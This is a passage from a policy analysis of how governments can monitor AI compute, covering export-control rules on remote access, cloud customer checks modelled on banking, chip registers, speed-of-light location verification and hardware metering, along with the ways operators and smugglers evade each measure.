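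In November 2026, BIS issued a licensing rule for data centres with Chinese customers without waiting for the Senate. The rule applies above about 760 H100s. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires data centres to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership, which would help identify subsidiaries under unrelated names. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, so a provider also has to know something about what its customer is doing.

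The licence requirement continues to apply after the sale, so a data centre that buys chips for local customers needs a licence if it later rents them to a Chinese company. Centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions". In May, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had still let data centre operators continue existing services. Morrison Foerster thinks some of the new rule's assertions about the legality of earlier arrangements are contestable.

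Customers may be able to avoid this rule too by splitting their compute among providers. The rule counts the total compute at a single data centre or across "linked data centers", which share resources and work as a unified whole. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of three unrelated providers and apparently stay below the rule's threshold at each, as long as nobody treated the sites as linked. Together, its 2,100 chips could reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the reporting threshold in the EU's AI Act, in about four and a half months.

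The rule also targets data centres overseas. It apparently does not cover a Chinese company that rents chips inside the United States, because nobody exports anything. This gap is one reason the Remote Access Security Act would still matter.

Another rule, from January 2026, covers certain chips that American companies may sell to China under licence. The buyer in China must screen its own customers and keep prohibited users from reaching the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). This is a much weaker safeguard than checks by an American provider, because the buyer earns money from the users it is supposed to exclude and American officials would find it hard to inspect its records.

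Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act in June 2026 to let providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026). Legal permission might help a provider that already wants to report a customer but fears breaking a contract or a privacy law. A provider that would rather keep the customer would still have no reason to report, so officials could not conclude anything from a lack of reports.

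### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed a broader set of customer checks in August 2024 as part of SB 1047, a bill on the safety of large AI models. The checks would have applied to operators of clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, the same figure that BIS proposed a few weeks later for its reporting rule. When a customer used enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, the operator would have had to record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator would also have needed to be able to shut down the customer's work promptly.

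Unlike the federal proposal, SB 1047 treated foreign and American customers the same. It also did not require routine reports. Operators would have kept the records for seven years and given them to the state's attorney general on request. Investigators could have used them after an incident, but officials would not have had current information on who was training what. The duty also depended on how much compute the customer used at one operator, so a developer using three providers might have avoided it.

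Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it covered models based on their size and cost rather than how risky their use was, so the veto is weak evidence about the merits of customer checks. SB 53, the narrower law that California passed a year later, does not include these checks.

### How well customer checks work in banking

Banks have had to identify customers, keep records and report suspicious payments for decades. Heim and colleagues present these duties as a model for cloud providers and point out that far fewer companies can supply compute for frontier AI than can offer bank accounts. The precedent shows that governments can impose such duties on a whole industry, but the results in finance have been mixed.

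Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested similar checks for *Global Shell Games* (2012). They posed as consultants and sent more than 7,000 emails to firms that set up companies for clients, asking for a company whose owner would remain anonymous. International standards require these firms to ask for proof of identity. In nearly half of the replies, the firms did not ask for proper documents, and in about a fifth they asked for none at all. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States. Cloud resellers may be similarly lax, since they would stand between providers and users much as these firms stand between banks and the real owners of companies.

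Banks also neglect checks that cost them money. When TD Bank pleaded guilty in the United States in October 2024, prosecutors found that it had failed to monitor 92 percent of its transaction volume, or about $18 trillion, over six years. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1 percent of laundered money. That figure is a poor measure of how well the checks work, because nobody knows how much money is laundered and the figure leaves out criminals whom banks turned away.

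Reports on very large compute customers would be easier to investigate than reports from banks. American financial firms file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year, far more than investigators can follow up, whereas very few customers rent 26,000 H100s. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, such a customer would pay about $112 million for 90 days, and officials could examine each contract of that size individually. But a provider that turned the customer away would lose that revenue, so it has a stronger motive than most bank branches to accept a doubtful explanation. The experience of banks therefore supports checks on a few very large customers, with outside auditors, much better than it supports checks on everyone.

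### Privacy, foreign providers and companies that own their clusters

Limiting the checks to large customers also answers much of the privacy objection. The 2024 proposal would have required identity checks for foreign customers of any size, including individuals who rent a single server to run a website. Heim and colleagues, who worry that some proposed measures are too broad and may breach confidentiality, would collect information only on customers with enough compute to develop or deploy frontier models. Nearly all of these customers are companies, which privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation protect much less than they protect individuals.

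Trade secrets are harder to protect. A provider's records show when a developer started a large run and how much it spent, and some providers, such as Google and Microsoft, build competing models. But the provider already has most of this information, so reporting it adds risk mainly because the government office that receives it could leak it.

Customers who dislike the checks could move to a provider in another country. Epoch AI estimates that companies other than the five largest American hyperscalers held nearly 6 million H100-equivalents in late 2025. The developer in the worked example needs 78,000, or 1.3 percent of that total, although much of this capacity is not for rent. Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme depends on several countries adopting it.

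Export controls reduce this problem because they apply to the chip wherever it goes. A Malaysian provider with Nvidia chips has to follow the November 2026 rule even if it has no American owner. Governments that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions and tighter limits on chips under the rule, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The controls don't help with providers that use Huawei's chips. The rule also covers only customers from certain countries, so an American developer could still avoid customer checks at home by renting abroad.

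Companies that train models on their own clusters have no outside provider to report on them. Heim and colleagues would treat a company's internal computing division as a provider, so that Meta, for example, could not avoid the rules by calling its training internal. This would close the legal gap, but the company would be reporting on itself, and officials would have no more reason to trust its report than one from any other cluster owner.

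Provider reports would be most useful for checking developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their compute. An official could compare Anthropic's account of a training run with Amazon's record of the chip-hours used at New Carlisle, much as the UN arms register lets readers compare an importer's report with an exporter's. However, Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so its record would not be fully independent. There would usually be no second record of Google's and Meta's own training.

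## What checks built into or around the chips can prove

When a company trains a model on its own chips, there is no second record of the training, but hardware might provide one. Researchers have proposed registers that track each chip by serial number, signals that narrow down where a chip could be, meters inside the chip, and instruments on the power and network cables around it.

Much of the demand for such checks comes from concern about smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each smuggled chip equalled one H100, including them would raise Epoch AI's figure for Chinese companies, 1.12 million H100-equivalents, by 40 percent.

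Nobody has counted the smuggled chips directly. Jacob Feldgoise, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner that prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes and that researchers extrapolate from these. Their estimates depend heavily on how much smuggling they assume goes undetected. If the exposed schemes had moved 50,000 chips, for example, the estimated total would be 100,000 assuming half of all smuggling went undetected, and 500,000 assuming nine-tenths did.

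*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and trade data to trace restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia, among other channels. American authorities have secretly put tracking devices into some shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Such a device can't locate the chips once someone has separated it from them.

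### Registers of individual chips

A chip register would have an entry for each AI chip, created at the factory and updated whenever the chip is sold, installed, moved or scrapped. If everyone reports honestly, officials can look up who is responsible for a chip and where it should be, but the entry alone does not prove that the chip is there.

Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking is feasible for new chips because so few companies can make them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the lithography machines used to produce the most advanced processors.

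These suppliers could also check each other's figures. Suppose each chip of a certain model needs eight stacks of memory, and memory makers report selling 8.4 million stacks to the chip's designer, enough for 1.05 million chips. If the designer registers only 900,000 chips, it has to explain the other 150,000, for instance by showing unused stock or faulty parts.

Tracking becomes harder after the first sale. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how Nvidia's chips reach customers directly, through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro, or through a few large distributors and many small resellers. Officials could trace a random sample of chips through invoices and shipping papers, but Avellar and Grunewald rate this method's effectiveness as low because sellers can forge documents and hide behind obscure corporate structures. Semiconductor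 Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes the older method of having employees follow a production run and account for every sealed crate, which is expensive and hard to do for millions of chips.

American export records would not yet make a good register, because BIS can see how many chips a company has received in total but not how many are at a site today. Its general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Only foreign data centres that BIS has approved in advance under a special programme must keep such logs and report twice a year.

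A criminal case from 2026 shows why inspectors can't rely on serial numbers alone. American prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, non-working replica servers with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers stood in for machines already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly impersonated an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. An inspector who only compared stickers with a list would have found every server in place, so Avellar and Grunewald recommend testing whether the equipment works.

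A register that starts at the factory also misses chips already sold, about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 and perhaps 50 million now. Their owners would have to declare them, and some chips may have changed hands several times since the last official record. If the world's stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, these older chips would make up 40 percent of it after one year and 16 percent after two, but tens of millions of H100-equivalents of them would still be in use or in storage.

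### Location from the speed of light

A chip can prove that it is near a certain place by answering a message quickly. The check has three steps.

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

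The signal had to travel to the chip and back, so

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Light travels about 300 kilometres per millisecond in a vacuum and 200 in optical fibre. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after a signal is sent to it, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way. The chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away, or about 1,000 if the signal travelled through fibre. The 1,500-kilometre limit holds for any connection, but the 1,000-kilometre limit is safe only if the owner has no faster connection, such as a radio link.

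An owner can delay a chip's reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster than light. A fast reply to a server in Tokyo can therefore prove that the chip is near Tokyo, and so not in Beijing, but a slow reply does not prove that it is in Beijing. The check assumes that the secret key stays in the chip. Scher and Thiergart call protecting the key the main security issue, because anyone who extracted it could answer from another place.

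*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Asher Brass and Onni Aarne, IAPS, 2024) points out that the method requires very fast replies near some borders. Seoul is about 600 kilometres from Qingdao in China, so a server in Seoul can rule out that a chip is in Qingdao only if the reply arrives in under 4 milliseconds. For a server in Gdansk, Poland, to rule out the Russian exclave of Kaliningrad, about 100 kilometres away, the limit is 0.67 milliseconds. Both limits include the time the chip takes to sign the message.

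Real networks are slower than the formula assumes. In Brass and Aarne's example, data from Moscow to New York travels 11,050 kilometres through several European cities, although the direct distance is about 7,500. The round trip in fibre takes at least 110 milliseconds, which gives a vacuum limit of almost 16,600 kilometres, more than twice the true distance. Based on experiments with real network delays, Brass and Aarne expect that the vacuum limit might fail to confirm a chip's location in more than half of cases, even when the owner reports it truthfully. Servers closer to the data centres would help. With very good server coverage, recent algorithms have reached a median error below 10 kilometres, but most research on such methods does not cover owners who cheat.

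Alternatives to delay-based location checks are easier to fool. Researchers have faked GPS signals with equipment costing about $200, and GPS reception is often poor inside data centres. Brass and Aarne estimate that a delay-based system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, because it probably needs only software on the chips and a network of servers.

CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026) is more cautious and expects location verification to have a "feasible but non-trivial cost". Feldgoise and his colleagues compared delay checks with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar. This result favours delay checks, but it comes from a model, and officials do not yet use these checks to enforce export controls.

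CSET also judged several methods by whether they are verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Its conclusions partly differ from Avellar and Grunewald's ratings.

| Check | Maturity (Avellar and Grunewald) | Effectiveness (Avellar and Grunewald) | Meets CSET's four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit to the site | established | high | yes |
| Video inspection | relatively established | medium | no |
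| Owner sends in chips on request | novel | high | no |
| Signal delay | novel | high | yes |

Both teams would combine delay checks with visits. Chips do not respond to delay checks while they are in a crate or a warehouse, so the checks reveal little about the period when many diversions probably happen. A chip that never comes online at its intended site could still give inspectors a reason to visit.

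Nvidia already sells customers part of the necessary technology. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether the technology could prevent smuggling. Smugglers will presumably leave it off as long as using it is optional.

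### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require exporters to use a check like this. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill would require security mechanisms on advanced AI chips before export and make exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text, which would give the Commerce Department one year after enactment to impose the requirement on chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The law would therefore add nothing to a register of chips inside the United States, and it would cover chips already abroad only if they were re-exported or transferred.

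The bill also accepts mechanisms other than location signals, including "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that an owner could move incriminating equipment before a scheduled visit, and notes that nuclear inspectors use random or short-notice visits for this reason. The objection is sound, but "periodic" does not rule out surprise visits, and the department could require them. CSET proposes initially letting companies choose among methods that meet its criteria, so that officials can compare results before mandating one.

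In July 2026, members of Congress moved to add the act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, a move Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the chip measures on 3 December (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). His was the last approval the bills needed to join the package, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). As of 4 December, the final text had not been released, so Congress had not yet passed it.

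### Meters inside the chip

Location checks don't show what a chip is doing. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor. This "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world, monitors the data and instructions that pass in and out, and signs statements about them. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can no longer sign anything.

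The processors can also combine their records. A developer could prove that it trained a model with less than a certain number of FLOP without revealing the exact figure, the data or the code.

Signed records from chips can reduce the amount of computing that an owner's declaration leaves unexplained. For example, a company with 10,000 H100s declares that it did one training run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 30 days. At their 16-bit peak, the chips could have done 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time. An inspector who knows only the number of chips has to allow for another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of undeclared work, twice the reporting threshold in the EU's AI Act. If signed records from all the chips add up to 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the unexplained part falls to 4 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold. The signatures also tie each count to one chip, so the company cannot change the figures later without being detected.

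This works only if the enclosure can resist tampering by a government's engineers and all sides trust the people who designed and built it. Petrie and colleagues would therefore make the design open source and have the interested parties monitor the supply chain. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the device needs an accurate clock, since some guarantees apply to a period of time.

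Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates on-chip metering as plausible but says it has no working prototypes. He cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop it, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. If the companies had started in January 2026, the meters would become widespread between mid-2031 and the end of 2033.

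One design uses 10,000 small security blocks with up to 40,000 transistors each. That is at most half a percent of an H100's 80 billion transistors, so space on the chip is not the main obstacle. The H100 already has counters for operations and network traffic, but engineers built them for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against an owner who wants to cheat.

Researchers have tested a simpler way to tell whether a chip is busy. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), a verifier gives a graphics processor small computing tasks and times the answers. The timing changed measurably when the processor was also running a language model, because the tasks and the model competed for the same circuits.

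One of the tasks is to multiply two large tables of numbers. The verifier can check the answer without repeating the whole calculation by multiplying both the original product and the claimed answer by a random list of zeros and ones, then comparing the results. Rounding errors aside, each round catches a wrong answer at least half the time, so the five rounds used in the experiment catch at least 31 of 32 wrong answers on average. The method can show that a processor is occupied, but not whether it is training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather.

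### Power meters, network taps and repeated work

Inspectors could also take measurements around the chips without modifying them. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) suggest power meters and devices that copy the data passing between chips. Some versions would work with chips already installed, which is a major advantage over new meters inside the chip.

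Power use shows how hard a data centre is working, but it cannot alone distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Ansari reports that software using measurements of power, network traffic and chip activity identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested such software on operators who disguise their work, and Ansari found no published rate of false alarms.

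A power meter is more useful for limiting how much work an operator can have left out. If a site uses 7,000 megawatt-hours in a month and its declared jobs account for 6,300, at most a tenth of the energy could have gone to undeclared work. But inspectors must know how much energy the declared jobs needed, since an operator could exaggerate that figure to hide other work. Baker and colleagues list modelling this energy use among the problems researchers still have to solve.

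To check the declared jobs themselves, a verifier can repeat a random sample and compare the results. If the operator has misreported a share p of its records, k random checks find at least one false record with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A verifier that checks 3,200 records at random has a 96 percent chance of catching an operator that misreported one record in a thousand, however many records there are. If only one record in a million is false, the chance falls to 0.3 percent. Random checks are therefore good at finding large-scale misreporting but unlikely to catch an isolated false entry.

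The operator must not be able to rewrite its records after it learns which ones the verifier has chosen. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, June 2026) describes a design that would prevent this. All data entering or leaving a cluster would pass through a gateway, which would calculate a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data. The verifier would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the data. The verifier could later pick a hash and ask for the matching data, which the operator would send to a secure facility for checking.

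Optical splitters would give the operator and the verifier each a copy of the light signals, so the two would not have to trust the same processor. The operator could confirm that only hashes left the site, and the verifier could confirm that nobody had changed them. The gateway would also even out the timing of the data and overwrite unused fields, making it harder for the operator to hide messages in either.

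Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, even with the gateway, a cluster of 200,000 chips could in the worst case secretly send out about 40 megabits per second in its models' answers, enough to transfer a one-terabyte model in less than three days. They propose reducing this mainly by making the answers exactly reproducible. The gateway also works only if the cluster has no other connection to the outside, which inspectors would have to ensure by monitoring the building. Nobody has built the gateway yet, but its designers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

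Repeating the work requires a computing facility that both sides trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order" between rival states. They add that physical access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors with permission to count chips and install cameras could start now, but many governments would find inspectors harder to accept than a sealed device.

### Objections

The American Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America. Foster has an interest in the requirements being seen as feasible, Nvidia's staff put nothing in writing, and the company did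 not respond to the magazine. CSET's finding that delay checks are feasible is better evidence. CSET also supports part of the industry's complaint, because it thinks the debate has paid too little attention to the checks' shortcomings.

Opponents also fear that the bill would create a new "Clipper Chip", a 1990s device designed to let the American government read encrypted messages. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that defends the bill, replies that checking a chip's location does not require access to anyone's data. This is a good answer for location software but a weaker one for guarantee processors, which can see a chip's data and which an authority could set to block certain work. A flaw in these processors, or a government that abused them, could stop a whole data centre. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

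Surveillance is a related worry. According to CAIS Action Fund, companies would receive the location data under the bill and notify the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering, but a chip maker would still know roughly where its customers' hardware is. CSET proposes that an independent organisation, certified by BIS, run the servers, partly to avoid conflicts of interest.

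Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and that location means little by itself, since a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or belong to a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Megaspeed's sales to Chinese customers show that the point about location is correct, so officials would need to check customers as well. The point about feasibility is less convincing, because export control needs only occasional automatic checks that a chip is still in the right country.

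Few supporters of controls built into chips claim that these can replace enforcement by institutions, which is the question CSIS raises. Avellar and Grunewald expect the checks to detect violations that officials must then investigate. They also want private companies and auditors to do much of the checking, because BIS has few staff and outdated technology.

These checks are harder to apply to older chips and to chips from foreign companies. Some existing chips can sign messages and might need only new software, but Baker and colleagues think owners may have to replace insecure ones. American law can't require Huawei to add location checks to chips it makes and sells in China. Even if Huawei did add them, American officials would have to trust its keys. Only an agreement that included China could solve this, and each side would want to inspect the other's chip production.

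### Chips that never answer

All these methods work only on chips that somebody has already identified. A server can challenge a chip only if it has the chip's key, and inspectors can install a meter or a tap only in a building they know about. Cankaya and colleagues explicitly leave undeclared clusters out of their design. The strongest promise that Petrie and colleagues describe, that nobody has trained a model above some size, also applies only to a particular set of devices.

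In the hypothetical country with twelve clusters, officials could install all these instruments at the ten registered clusters and still learn nothing about the other two.

A register that records chips from the factory onward can do better, because chipmakers supply a total to check against. Suppose they ship a million chips and 950,000 respond to a location check. Inspectors find another 15,000 in warehouses, and owners prove they scrapped 10,000. That leaves 25,000 chips unaccounted for, and the register lists the last known buyer of each. Officials would know how many chips to look for and whom to question, but not where the chips were. If all 25,000 were H100s in one cluster, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months at 40 percent of their peak speed.

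Many of the 25,000 chips might be broken, or disconnected from the internet for security reasons, so a missing response justifies an investigation but doesn't prove smuggling. The subtraction also works only for chips that manufacturers report, and it can't reveal chips sold before the register began.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as violations require less compute, the first part of an international agreement to fail would be finding hidden capacity. Satellites can help find large sites, but governments may have to rely on people to find smaller ones. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and intelligence work, none of which requires new chips. An engineer can report an unregistered cluster, but a small site employs few engineers, and its owner can choose loyal ones.
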